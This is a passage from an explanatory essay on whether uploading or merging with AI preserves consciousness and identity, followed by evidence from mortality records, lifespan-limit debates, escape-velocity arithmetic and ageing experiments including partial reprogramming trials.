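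Bodily continuity handles copies best, but it has trouble with gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of the woman's brain each month for 100 months. If she has died by the end, it should be possible to say when, but no month looks like a good candidate. Perhaps she dies by degrees, but then so might the rest of us, as our brains lose cells and replace their matter. If she survives the 100 months, she should also survive if the surgeons take a few hours or a few seconds, and it is not obvious why replacing the whole brain at once should be different.

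One argument concludes that instant destructive uploading is death, and the other that it is survival. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages of gradual uploading matter. A ship whose planks the crew replace one at a time is arguably the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is not. He leans towards optimism, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan and is much more confident about gradual uploading. Kurzweil's mind back-ups would be copies made from records, so the case that a person survives through them is weaker than for gradual uploading. If someone backs up her mind on Monday and dies on Thursday, Parfit's view suggests that she has lost roughly three days, while the bodily view implies that she has not survived at all.

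### Merging

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that merging with AI is safe, though it seems safer than uploading because the living brain stays in place. Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?* sets out her argument using an imaginary product called Merge. If microchips cannot support experience, replacing parts of the brain with them would reduce a person's conscious life and could eventually end it. Even if they can, the change might be so radical that the customer is no longer the same person. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) also warns that people who enhance themselves may lose their identity.

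The first worry applies only to the extent that chips replace neurons. An implant that sends signals to an intact brain is more like a hearing aid, and the phones and chatbots Altman mentions replace no brain tissue.

The obvious reply to the second worry is that people already change enormously. A woman of fifty has different beliefs, tastes and abilities than she had at five, and nobody thinks the child died. Chalmers extends this to enhancement: he thinks a person could survive even a complete overhaul of her mind if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage.

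That reply is weaker for merging than for uploading. In the gradual replacement argument, each chip does exactly what the old neuron did. Enhancement is supposed to change what the brain does, so the argument doesn't show that experience would stay the same. It also matters how quickly AI takes over a person's thinking, and how much of it. An engineer might feel that she had grown if AI came to do half of her thinking over forty years, but if it came to do 99% within a week, it would be harder to say that she was the one who had become cleverer.

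Tononi and Koch argue from integrated information theory that two people talking form a connected system, but its integrated information (Φ) is far below that of either brain, so there are two experiences and no joint one. The same would presumably be true of an engineer linked to an ordinary computer. The computer's answers might seem like her own thoughts, but the computer would remain outside her experience. If her brain were connected to brain-like hardware so tightly that the whole had a higher Φ than her brain, the theory implies that the whole would be conscious and her brain would no longer have a separate experience. This could mean that she had merged with the AI or that a larger mind had replaced hers.

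### What evidence could bear on either question

Asking an upload whether it is conscious or the same person will not settle much. A respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) points out that a faithful emulation of someone who looked forward to uploading would say it was delighted. A faithful emulation of a sceptic would probably be upset. Chalmers makes a similar point about his thought experiment of switching between neurons and chips. He sees no point in running it, because we already know that the patient will report no change. If a patient did report one, the most likely explanation would be that the chip was a poor copy.

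Brain experiments could still show how much of a neuron's chemistry affects what the rest of the brain does, and so whether a working duplicate is possible. Researchers can also test theories of consciousness on people. Tononi and Koch want to check whether Φ collapses under anaesthesia and in dreamless sleep, and returns in dreams. If their theory kept passing such tests, they would apply it to harder cases, including computers. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) similarly argues that the outcome of the dispute will depend on how well each theory explains human consciousness, however sophisticated AI becomes.

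A human brain combines living tissue, dense feedback and the right functional organisation, while a computer could have some of these without the others. Several theories of consciousness could therefore fit every human experiment and still disagree about whether a computer is conscious. We would then have to choose between them on grounds such as simplicity, which is a weaker basis than experiment for deciding whether to destroy one's brain in order to upload.

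Evidence is even less able to settle questions of identity. In the duplication case, people can agree about every cell, file and memory and still disagree about who, if anyone, is the original person. Chalmers expects that if gradual uploading became common, most people would come to see it as survival, because friends who had uploaded would seem unchanged. He may well be right, but those friends would seem unchanged whether or not they had survived.

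A superintelligence might find a decisive argument that people have missed, and it could certainly learn far more about brains, but it would still have no instrument that detects experience directly. Its own testimony would not help much. If it ran on ordinary chips and said it was conscious, many functionalists might believe it, while supporters of integrated information theory would expect a machine that felt nothing to say the same. It might conclude that there is no further fact about identity to discover. It could then tell the woman exactly how much of her memory and character an emulation would keep, but she would still have to decide whether that was enough.

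## What mortality records say about the limits of human life

Governments have counted deaths by age for well over a century, and demographers use those counts to work out how quickly life expectancy is rising. There is much less evidence about whether anyone could live far beyond 122, and it comes from the few people who have lived past 110.

### Three years per decade

S. Jay Olshansky, a professor of public health at the University of Illinois Chicago, argued in *Science* in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow even if medicine advanced faster. He thought it "highly unlikely" that the average would pass 85. He and three colleagues tested this against later data in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (*Nature Aging*, 2024). According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, they examined death rates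 from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight longest-lived countries: Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden and Spain.

A population passed the study's test for radical life extension if its period life expectancy rose at a rate of three years per decade. Only Hong Kong in the 1990s and South Korea in the 2010s passed, according to physician Peter Attia's website. In the 2010s, life expectancy in eight of the ten populations rose at a rate of less than two years per decade. Over the whole study period, the longest-lived populations gained six and a half years on average (University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*), or about 2.2 years per decade. Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 are expected to reach 100.

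Olshansky and colleagues wrote that radical life extension "remains implausible" in long-lived countries unless new technologies address ageing itself, and Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall". Willcox, one of his co-authors, thinks that slowing ageing might add decades of healthy life, but that this will take years and perhaps decades to appear (University of Hawaii (2024)). Amodei and Kurzweil expect AI to produce treatments that slow ageing, so the study doesn't contradict them, but it undermines Amodei's remark that a doubling of the lifespan would be "on trend".

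In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Olshansky's best-known opponents, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), instead tracked the highest life expectancy of any country each year. That record had risen by three months a year for 160 years, while experts kept announcing ceilings that turned out to be wrong. Oeppen said there must be a limit somewhere, "but we're nowhere near it" (Los Angeles Times' *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says*). *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity*, a later review by Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher (2020), traced the record from 46 years for Swedish women in 1840 to more than 87 for Japanese women in 2016.

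The optimists' trend of a quarter of a year per year adds only 2.5 years per decade, which is below Olshansky's threshold of three. A country could therefore miss his threshold and still keep up with the historical record. The results for the 2010s are stronger evidence of a slowdown, because gains of under two years per decade fall short of both standards. The historical trend may also be less steady than it looks. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* argues that the pace has varied with the source of the gains, which came more slowly from treating heart disease than from fighting infections.

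Olshansky says the new data confirm his 1990 prediction. They do confirm the slowdown, but it is too early to tell whether life expectancy will stop at the ceiling he predicted, because Japan has only just reached it. Attia puts life expectancy in Japan at about 82 for men and 88 for women, or roughly 85 overall.

### Why each extra year is harder to gain

Life expectancy rose in the twentieth century largely because fewer people died young, and early deaths are now rare in the longest-lived countries. Attia reports that preventing every death before the age of 50 would raise life expectancy there by only 1 to 1.5 years. Further gains have to come mostly from reducing deaths among older people, whose risk of dying climbs steeply with age.

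It is broadly accepted that this risk grows exponentially from early adulthood, as *Regularities in human mortality after age 105* notes. The pattern is called the Gompertz law, after the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz. The risk doubles about every eight years, so an 80-year-old is about twice as likely to die within a year as a 72-year-old. In symbols:

risk of death at age x = A × 2^(x/8)

Here A sets the overall level of risk. Suppose medicine halved the risk at every age. An 80-year-old would then face the risk that a 72-year-old faces now, and the whole pattern of deaths would move eight years later. Each further eight years needs another halving, so adding L years takes a cut of 1 − 2^(−L/8):

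| Years added | Halvings needed | Cut in death rates at every age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one eighth | 8% |
| 8 | 1 | 50% |
| 16 | 2 | 75% |
| 40 | 5 | 97% |
| 65 | about 8 | 99.6% |

The change in the last row would raise life expectancy from 85 to 150. The figure in the first row is close to Olshansky and colleagues' calculation that Japanese men would need a 9.5% cut in death rates at all ages to gain one year of life expectancy.

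The same calculation shows why curing a single disease adds little to life expectancy. Eliminating a disease that caused a quarter of all deaths at every adult age would add only about 3.3 years, because the survivors would soon die of something else. Olshansky compares this to a game of Whac-a-Mole in which the moles come up faster the longer one plays.

Another approach would be to slow the doubling itself. Vaupel and colleagues imagine a breakthrough after which it would take two years to grow one year older. If a treatment stretched the doubling time from eight years to sixteen from the age of 30, a 110-year-old would have the risk of death that a 70-year-old has now. Someone who would have died at 85 would typically live to about 124. (The figure is not 140, because people would also spend twice as long at each level of risk.) This would extend life about as much as a 97% cut in death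 rates. People who were already old would gain much less, only about twelve years if they started the treatment at 60.

Past progress seems to have come from lowering the risk of dying, not from slowing its rise with age. Vaupel and colleagues found that a Frenchwoman of 70 in 2016 had the same risk of dying as one of 59 half a century earlier. Across four countries, people reached a given level of risk about a decade later, on average, than before. Christensen (2023) writes in *Biodemography of Aging, Celebrating James W. Vaupel, PhD* that comparisons of several primate populations suggest life expectancy can keep improving but we probably can't slow the rate of ageing. Those animals had not received drugs designed to slow ageing, so the comparisons don't test whether such drugs could work.

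Olshansky and colleagues also used a thought experiment to make radical life extension look absurd. If Japanese women's life expectancy rose by three years per decade until late this century, it would reach about 110. About one in five women would live past 120, and 6% would reach 150. Nearly a third of those who passed 120 would therefore reach 150, which would require their risk of death to average about 4% a year, compared with 7% for Swedish women aged 85 today. If everyone died 22 years later than they do today, almost nobody would be alive at 150, so the 6% figure depends on assumptions about mortality at ages that nobody has reached.

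### Generations and regions

Period life expectancy can mislead, because nobody lives a whole life at one year's death rates. A girl born in 2000 will turn 80 in 2080, when the risk of dying at that age may be much lower than it was in 2000. Cohort life expectancy avoids this problem by averaging the actual lifespans of people born in the same year. But many people born since 1939 are still alive, so researchers have to forecast when they will die. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) made these forecasts for 23 high-income countries, using six methods and birth years up to 2000.

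From the 1900 birth cohort to the 1938 cohort, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years per birth year. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The six methods instead predict gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, 37% to 52% slower, and no cohort averaging 100. Vaupel and colleagues had been more hopeful, calculating that half of the French children born in 2000 would reach 101 if life expectancy kept rising by two years per decade. Part of the difference arises because the age that half of a cohort reaches is usually a few years above the cohort's average.

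Forecasts of this kind have sometimes been too low. Andrade and colleagues tested their methods by "forecasting" the already known lifespans of people born between 1919 and 1938. Depending on the method, the errors for the leading countries were 13% to 79% as large as the current gap between that method's forecasts and the old trend. Bias could therefore account for anywhere from very little to most of the apparent slowdown.

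The best evidence for the slowdown doesn't depend on a forecast, because everyone in the study has already passed the ages that account for most of it. In Switzerland, 54% of the slowdown comes from ages under five and 70% from ages under twenty. Child deaths are now so rare that preventing more of them would add little to life expectancy. This makes a slowdown very likely, but we can't infer much from it about how long old people could live, and Andrade and colleagues say that their findings are not evidence for or against a biological limit. When they doubled the pace of improvement at every age, the Swiss gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the earlier 0.52. AI optimists, however, expect much more than a doubling.

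National averages also hide large differences within countries. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions of Western Europe, home to about 400 million people, from 1992 to 2019. Until the mid-2000s, life expectancy rose by an average of about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–19, the annual gains had fallen to 55 days for men and 35 for women. Gains slowed the most in regions that had lagged behind.

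Life expectancy kept rising in the top tenth of regions. Men there gained 90 days a year in the 1990s and 77 in the 2010s, while women gained 60 and then 44. Bonnet and colleagues describe the pace at the top as remarkably stable, which seems too strong for women, whose gains fell by about a quarter. Even the men's 77 days a year add up to only 2.1 years per decade. The regions in the top tenth also changed, and those that led in the 1990s have since slowed. Western inner London rose from 132nd place for men in 2005 to first in 2019, which may partly reflect who can afford to live there.

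Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that biology caused the recent slowdown. If people were approaching a biological limit, progress should slow first among the oldest. Instead, it slowed among people aged 55 to 74. Women's risk of dying at those ages fell by 2.1% a year in the 1990s but only 0.7% a year in the 2010s. Between 75 and 84, the pace hardly changed. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* found that progress against heart disease and cancer slowed in many countries after 2011, while average body weight kept rising. Countries can act on these causes. A limit could still exist at higher ages, since Vaupel and colleagues found little change in death rates after 100.

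### The oldest people on record

Average lifespans can rise without anyone breaking the record for the longest life, so they don't show whether the maximum is rising too. In *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan* (2016), Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg argued that people had already reached the maximum. The highest ages at death in the four countries they studied, the United States, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, rose quickly from the 1970s but levelled off around 1995, according to Albert Einstein College of Medicine (2016). Dong and colleagues put the average maximum lifespan at 115 and treated Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122, as an outlier. They calculated that the chance of anyone in the world reaching 125 in a given year was below 1 in 10,000.

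Kwon (2017) reports in *Evidence for Human Lifespan Limit Contested* that five groups of scientists published formal rebuttals. In *The dynamic upper limit of human lifespan*, Newman and Easteal (2017) blamed the result on uneven sample sizes, rounding errors and a mistake with logarithms, and found that the limit was flexible and rising. Calment's record has stood since 1997, which is also weak evidence of a limit because, as Vaupel and colleagues note, an earlier record lasted 52 years.

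Elisabetta Barbi and colleagues (2018) studied records of 3,836 Italians who had reached 105 and found that the risk of death seemed to level off at the highest ages instead of continuing to double. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Human mortality at extreme age*, reanalysed the Italian data together with French and international records. They found that from about 108 onwards people had a constant 49% chance of surviving each further year. They saw no sign of an age that nobody could pass, and thought a limit below about 130 implausible.

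Even if human life has no fixed limit, a person would have almost no chance of reaching 150 unless a treatment changed the odds. Belzile and colleagues compare a 110-year-old's chance of reaching 130 to that of tossing twenty heads in a row, which is less than one in a million. Reaching 150 would take forty heads in a row, or about one chance in a trillion.

Some of the dispute is about whether the recorded ages are correct. Saul Newman argued that a few misreported ages could produce a false plateau, since a 100-year-old listed as 110 would have a 100-year-old's lower risk of dying. In reply, Wachter, one of Barbi's co-authors, calculated in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus* (2018) that on Newman's assumptions, only 64 of every million 100-year-olds would live to 110. With an overall error rate of 0.5%, another 1,250 of the million would be recorded as ten years older than they were. About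 95% of supposed 110-year-olds would then be younger than recorded, through fraud or error. But researchers had collected birth entries for all the Italians over 110, and officials had written those entries in date order, in a separate volume for each year.

Wachter's reply is convincing about clerical errors in Italy, but it doesn't show that the plateau exists everywhere. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* points out that Italian death rates have, unusually, been falling even above age 105. Such a decline can make the risk of death appear to level off with age.

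Clerical checks also can't rule out one person living under another's name. *Evidence That Jeanne Calment Died in 1934—Not 1997* questions whether the person who died in 1997 was Calment. If people have a 50% chance of surviving each year after 110, about one 110-year-old in 5,600 would live as long as Calment reportedly did. The international database holds 1,119 verified people who reached 110, so her reported age would require great luck but wouldn't be absurd.

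Pearce and Raftery (2021), in *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*, think the case against Calment is weak, and their forecast barely changes if she is excluded. They combined a constant risk of death after 110 with projections of how many people in 13 countries will reach 110. They estimate a chance of over 99% that someone will break the record by 2100, 89% that someone will reach 126 by then, 44% for 128 and 13% for 130. The model does not assume that anyone will age more slowly, so these records would come from the growing number of people who reach 110.

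### Escape velocity

All these trends come from people who never took a treatment that slows ageing. Blagosklonny (2021) makes this objection in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, noting that such treatments have extended maximum lifespan in animals, while human medicine has so far treated diseases one at a time. Nobody could have predicted antibiotics from a complete record of deaths up to 1900, and today's records are no better for predicting what AI might invent.

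But Vaupel and colleagues point out that past gains already reflect remarkable advances against infections and heart disease, so new discoveries of similar size might only keep the trend going. Bonnet and colleagues recall that many experts in the 1960s thought progress had run out, shortly before better treatment of heart disease proved them wrong. The objection is a good reason not to treat the trends as a limit, but it doesn't show that a treatment for ageing will arrive or how much it would add to lifespans.

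The British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey thought one modest success in extending life could lead to unlimited further ones. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), he argued that a first treatment that lengthened healthy life by 30% would give patients about 20 more years, during which researchers could develop a better one. If death rates at every age fell by about 10% a year, remaining life expectancy would rise as people grew older. The risk of dying rises by roughly that much with each year of age, so medical progress would cancel the effect of ageing.

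Consider a woman of 65 with 20 years of remaining life expectancy. The table follows her under the Gompertz law, with risk doubling every eight years. Each figure is the number of years she could expect to have left if medical progress stopped at that point:

| Her age | No progress | Death rates fall 2% a year | Death rates fall 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 66 | 19.3 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
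| 67 | 18.5 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| 75 | 13.2 | 14.6 | 21.7 |
| 85 | 7.9 | 10.1 | 23.4 |
| 95 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 25.1 |

In this example the break-even rate is 8.3% a year, at which she would always have 20 years left. That rate would halve death rates at every age every eight years. At 2% a year, she could expect to live longer than she would without progress, but her remaining life expectancy would still fall as she aged.

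The arithmetic is sound, but the mortality records contain no evidence that death rates can fall so fast for long. In the regions that Bonnet and colleagues studied, the risk of dying in the age groups between 35 and 84 fell by 0.7% to 2.4% a year, depending on age, sex and decade. Even the break-even rate of 8.3% is about three and a half times the fastest of these declines. Among 85-year-old Swedish women, the risk of dying fell from about 17% in 1950 to 7% in 2018. Vaupel and colleagues describe this progress as dramatic, but it is only 1.3% a year. At de Grey's rate, the same improvement would have taken eight and a half years instead of 68.

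Death rates would also have to keep falling at that pace. De Grey calculated that if they fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. After 44 years of such declines, death rates would be 99% lower than at the start. Medicine alone could not achieve that at every age, because many young people die in accidents. De Grey based his hopes on proposals to repair seven kinds of damage that build up in the body, rather than on any observed fall in human death rates. In 2004 he thought effective treatments for people were at least 25 years away, and possibly 100.

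A century of medical progress compressed into a decade could briefly exceed escape velocity. If death rates would otherwise have fallen by 1.5% a year for a hundred years, they would instead fall by 14% a year for ten. But the total decline would be 78%, which would add only about 17 years to life expectancy, raising it from 85 to about 102. Amodei's forecast of 150 assumes that an ordinary century of progress would have doubled the human lifespan. A century of progress at the recent pace would fall far short of that unless it included a treatment that slowed or reversed ageing.

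## What experiments on ageing have shown in animals and people

Laboratory scientists can treat animals and measure how long they live, whereas demographers can only count deaths among people whose ageing nobody has treated. Such experiments date back to at least 1935, when McCay and colleagues found that restricting rats' diets could change how long they lived. *Open problems in ageing science* (Talay, Belikov and colleagues, 2025) calls this a breakthrough because many scientists had doubted that ageing could be studied by experiment.

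### From worms to monkeys

The largest gains in lifespan have come in a roundworm, *C. elegans*, that normally lives about 20 days. In 1993 the biochemist Cynthia Kenyon's laboratory doubled its lifespan with mutations in one gene, *daf-2*. *In Methuselah's Mould* (O'Neill, 2004) explains that the gene makes a receptor similar to the human ones for insulin and a related growth hormone, and that it normally speeds up the worm's ageing. Kenyon (2011) recalls in *The first long-lived mutants* that, until the last few decades, biologists did not think anything actively regulated ageing.

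Disabling another gene in the same pathway, *age-1*, extends life far more. According to *Positive Feedback between Transcriptional and Kinase Suppression in Nematodes with Extraordinary Longevity*, the first generation of these mutants lives 2 to 2.6 times as long as normal worms, and the second generation close to ten times as long. The second-generation mutants look and behave like normal worms a tenth their age. Bharill, Ayyadevara and colleagues (2013), in *Extreme Depletion of PIP3 Accompanies the Increased Life Span and Stress Tolerance*, describe this as the largest effect of any single mutation and add that no drug had come close.

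Mice normally live a little over two years, and long-lived mutants reach three or four. The most reliable drug results come from the US Interventions Testing Program, which tests each drug at three laboratories on genetically varied mice, so the results are less likely to depend on a quirk of one laboratory or inbred strain. In 2009 it reported that rapamycin, a drug used to prevent organ rejection in transplant patients, lengthened life even in mice that started it at 20 months, roughly equivalent to age 60 in people. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. A higher dose, started at nine months, raised median lifespan by 26% in females and 23% in males. In 2025 researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing combined rapamycin with trametinib, a cancer drug, and the mice lived about 30% longer, a bigger gain than from either drug alone.

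The programme also tested resveratrol, a compound in red wine, and found that it did not lengthen the lives of mice. Resveratrol had lengthened the life of yeast by 70%, and in 2004 David Sinclair of Harvard told O'Neill he would take it if that were feasible.

The main evidence in monkeys comes from two American studies that gave rhesus monkeys about 30% fewer calories for decades. At the University of Wisconsin, monkeys on the full diet died at about 1.8 times the rate of those on the restricted one. At the National Institute on Aging, the restricted monkeys lived no longer than the others. Wisconsin's full diet contained much more sugar than the institute's, and the monkeys ate as much as they liked, so that study may partly show the harm of overeating. The two teams later pooled their data and concluded that eating less improves monkeys' health and survival.

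| Animal | Normal lifespan | Treatment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 20 days | Disabled *age-1* gene | About 900%, or six months |
| Mouse | Just over two years | Rapamycin and trametinib | About 30%, or eight months |
| Rhesus monkey | About 26 years in captivity | 30% fewer calories | None in one study, modest in the other |

Nobody has run such an experiment on people, but people with Laron syndrome have a rare mutation that leaves them unable to respond to growth hormone, much like some of the long-lived mice. A group of them in Ecuador has had almost no cancer or diabetes, yet they have not lived unusually long, partly because of accidents and alcohol.

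### Why the gains shrink

The percentage gain is much smaller in mice than in worms, but the added time is similar, at six months for a worm and eight for a mouse. In 2005, Aubrey de Grey, who proposed escape velocity, suggested that this is because animals evolved ways to postpone ageing during a famine, and a famine lasts about as long for a short-lived animal as for a long-lived one. He concluded that eating less, or taking a drug that imitates its effects, would add only two or three years to a human life. This is why de Grey, who expects people to live to 1,000, wants to repair the body instead.

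Another possibility is that long-lived species already use the protective mechanisms that these treatments switch on, which leaves less to gain. Kenyon finds the same evolutionary history encouraging. She told O'Neill that the common ancestor of worms and people may have lived for two weeks, and that some of its descendants live 1,000 times longer, so "who knows what the limit is?" Her example shows that lifespan can change enormously, but that took hundreds of millions of years and a redesign of the whole animal, which is much more than a drug can do to an adult.

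Worms may also die of fewer things than people do. *Mutation of daf‐2 extends lifespan via tissue‐specific effectors* argues that these mutations work by suppressing particular fatal illnesses. For example, worms die in an early wave and a late one, and mutating *age-1* postpones the late deaths without reducing the early ones. If worms have only a couple of fatal illnesses, suppressing one can add a great deal of life. Old people are vulnerable to many, and the risk from all of them doubles every eight years.

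The comparison is not entirely fair to the larger animals, though, because the worms had a gene disabled from birth, whereas the monkeys only ate less. Nobody has tried anything as drastic on a monkey. Drastic changes also have side effects, and the population biologist Jim Carey complained to O'Neill that many reports of longer life gloss over problems such as sterility and severe weight loss. Kenyon's laboratory made worms live six times as long partly by removing their reproductive systems, although she thinks acting on the hormones directly would give the same lifespan and keep the worms fertile.

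### Partial reprogramming

Partial reprogramming aims to return old cells to a younger state, without relying on a famine response. Nearly every cell in a body carries the same DNA. Chemical marks on the DNA help determine which genes are active, and so whether a cell works as nerve or skin. These marks change with age, and Sinclair thinks ageing is largely a loss of the information they hold, according to *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* (Griffin, 2026).

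In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka found that four proteins, OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and c-MYC, can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic one, able to become any type of cell. These "Yamanaka factors", which switch other genes on and off, remove many signs of age but also erase the cell's specialised identity. In a living animal that would be disastrous, because a heart whose cells had lost their identity could not beat, and the reprogrammed cells can grow into teratomas, tumours that contain a jumble of tissues.

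Researchers therefore switch the factors on for a short time and stop before the cells lose their specialised identity. They usually add the genes with a switch that turns them on only while the animal takes doxycycline, an antibiotic. Many leave out c-MYC because it promotes cancer, and without it the other three genes are small enough to fit inside the harmless virus that carries them into cells.

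The right dose of reprogramming is hard to find. *Cell Reprogramming*, a November 2026 review, reports that too little may have no lasting effect, while too much can cause tumours or damage the structure of a tissue, and that the safe range differs between organs. In the heart, a short burst helps repair, but a long one impairs function. Cells that already carry a cancer-related mutation are a further worry. According to *A Narrative Review*, cells with a faulty *p53* gene are easier to reprogram, and sun-damaged skin contains many of them. The same review notes that several recent mouse studies found no increase in tumours. These results are only partly reassuring, because a mouse lives only about two years and a cancer in a person can take decades to appear.

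The first lifespan result, in 2016, came from mice with a mutation that makes them age very fast. *Reprogramming* reports that when researchers switched on all four factors two days a week, the mice lived for a median of 24 weeks instead of 18. Results in normal mice are weaker. *The long and winding road of reprogramming-induced rejuvenation* reports that the same group later found that several tissues in normal mice looked younger, but that the group gave no lifespan data. In another experiment, described in *Cognitive rejuvenation in old rats by hippocampal OSKM gene therapy*, middle-aged mice did better on a memory test but did not live longer.

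The most quoted result comes from Cano Macip, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Gene Therapy-Mediated Partial Reprogramming Extends Lifespan and Reverses Age-Related Changes*. They injected male mice aged 124 weeks, equivalent to about 77 human years, with viruses carrying the three safer factors, and gave them doxycycline every other week. Median remaining lifespan was 8.9 weeks in the control mice and 18.5 weeks in the treated mice, an increase of 109%. The treated mice were also less frail.

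*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (Ringel, Ringel and Caplan, 2025) cites this result as extending the remaining lifespan of old mice by more than 100%. That figure is correct but easy to misread, because the percentage depends heavily on when treatment starts. Counting from birth, the treated mice lived 142.5 weeks and the others 133, a gain of 7%. If researchers had treated mice at 33 weeks, with 100 weeks still to live, the same gain would have extended their remaining lifespan by only about 10%.

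Remaining life is still a reasonable measure for a treatment meant for the old, since no drug can change the years someone has already lived. Cano Macip and colleagues equate 129 mouse weeks with 80 human years, and by that conversion the treatment added the equivalent of about six human years. A medicine that did this in people would be remarkable, worth more than curing a disease that causes a quarter of all deaths, but it would fall far short of doubling the human lifespan.

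It is also a single study, by a company that develops gene therapies. The controls received a salt solution rather than an empty virus, although earlier work suggests an empty virus makes no difference. A later review, *Current advances and future prospects of cell reprogramming in progeroid syndromes*, still describes longer life in normal old mice as unproven.

### The first patients

In January 2026 the US drug regulator allowed Life Biosciences (2026), a company that Sinclair co-founded, to begin the first human trial of partial reprogramming. The treatment, ER-100, carries the same three factors into the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain. Glaucoma destroys these cells, and because they do not normally grow back, the loss of sight is permanent. The first patient, a man in his early seventies, received an injection in his left eye in April, according to National Geographic's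 *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). The trial will include 12 people with glaucoma and could last up to five years.

The company chose the eye partly for safety, because a tumour there is less likely to kill than one in some other organs. "The potential for catastrophic side effects is high," says Matt Kaeberlein, who co-founded a preventive medicine company, in Ledford (2026), *World-first*. If something goes wrong, doctors can switch the genes off by stopping the doxycycline.

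On 8 October Life Biosciences released results for the first three glaucoma patients in its trial, measured 56 days after a single injection of the lowest dose. None had a serious side effect, and the trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose. Two of the three improved on a standard test of how faint a light they could detect at points across their field of vision. In each of those two, at least 28% of the points improved by more than four decibels, the unit the test uses.

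Park (2026), in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, calls these early signs of improved vision. They could easily have another explanation, because the trial had no untreated group and scores on this test vary from day to day and often improve with practice. Newsbeast's *Εμμονή με την αιώνια νεότητα για τους δισεκατομμυριούχους της Σίλικον Βάλεϊ* reports that James Tsai, a glaucoma specialist not involved in the trial, suggested the treatment may have improved signals in cells that still worked, without regrowing any tissue. The results also don't include any measurement of whether the treated cells became younger.

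Even complete success would show only that doctors can restore sight, not that they can make a whole person younger. The company's chief scientist, Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, told Ledford that it was not yet looking at whole-body rejuvenation. Sinclair has become more hopeful since 2004, when he told O'Neill that an extra five years of life would be "great" and that there would be no Methuselahs. National Geographic reports that he developed ER-100 as a first step towards reversing ageing altogether.

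Sinclair's laboratory is also working on SL-100, a drug mixture that people could swallow and might reach every cell. In October 2026 it reported that fast-ageing mice on the mixture lived 25% longer on average, but the 15.4% gain in median lifespan was not statistically significant, according to Griffin. The study was small, unfinished and unpublished. Another Harvard group found that its own chemical cocktail had no effect on mice at some doses and poisoned them at others.

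### Why evidence from people comes slowly

A lifespan experiment takes about three weeks in worms and up to three years in mice, but it would take half a century in people who start treatment at 50. Trials that count diseases as well as deaths, like the planned metformin study, are shorter, but it isn't clear what a good result would prove. Only 58% of the experts on Kritchevsky and colleagues' panel agreed that a treatment would have slowed ageing if it delayed many age-related diseases with little in common except age.

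Biological age clocks could show whether a treatment slows ageing sooner than waiting to see how long people live. Researchers build a clock by measuring hundreds or thousands of chemical marks or proteins in people of different ages, then fitting a formula that uses them to predict age or the risk of death. If a 60-year-old's blood looks like that of a typical 50-year-old, the clock gives a biological age of 50. These readings help predict who will fall ill. But a treatment could improve a clock's reading without helping anyone live longer, just as dyeing grey hair removes a sign of age without extending life. Nobody has yet shown that any clock can replace survival as a measure of whether a treatment works.

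Reprogramming results are especially hard to interpret because the factors directly rewrite the marks that many clocks measure. *Current advances and future prospects of cell reprogramming in progeroid syndromes* points out that a younger reading may therefore show only that the genes switched on. Rentosertib, the lung drug that changed the readings of six protein clocks, presents a similar problem. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, notes that slower ageing is hard to separate from successful treatment of the disease, since sick lungs could make a patient's blood look old.

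Ageing clocks also give conflicting results. In an American trial called CALERIE, healthy adults cut their calories by about 12% for two years. One clock indicated that they were ageing 2% to 3% more slowly, while two others showed no effect. Without survival data, nobody can tell which result was right.

### De Grey's repair programme

These experiments have not established what causes ageing. *Perspectives on the essence and drivers of aging* (Cohen, Gorbunova and colleagues, 2025) collects answers from nine researchers. One emphasises inflammation, another emphasises changes in the marks on DNA, and a third points to damage to the DNA itself. João Pedro de Magalhães says that we do not yet know the cause, and that ageing may come from developmental processes that continue for too long.

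De Grey thinks medicine can do without the answer. A mechanic can keep a vintage car running by replacing rusty parts, without a theory of rust. His programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), lists seven kinds of damage and a repair for each:

| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Lost cells | Replace them with stem cells |
| Unwanted cells that refuse to die | Kill them with drugs or gene therapy |
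| Mutations that cause cancer | Remove the genes that let cells divide without limit, and top up stem cells every decade or so |
| Mutations in mitochondria, the cell's power plants | Put back-up copies of their genes in the nucleus |
| Waste inside cells | Add microbial enzymes that digest it |
| Waste between cells | Prompt the immune system to clear it |
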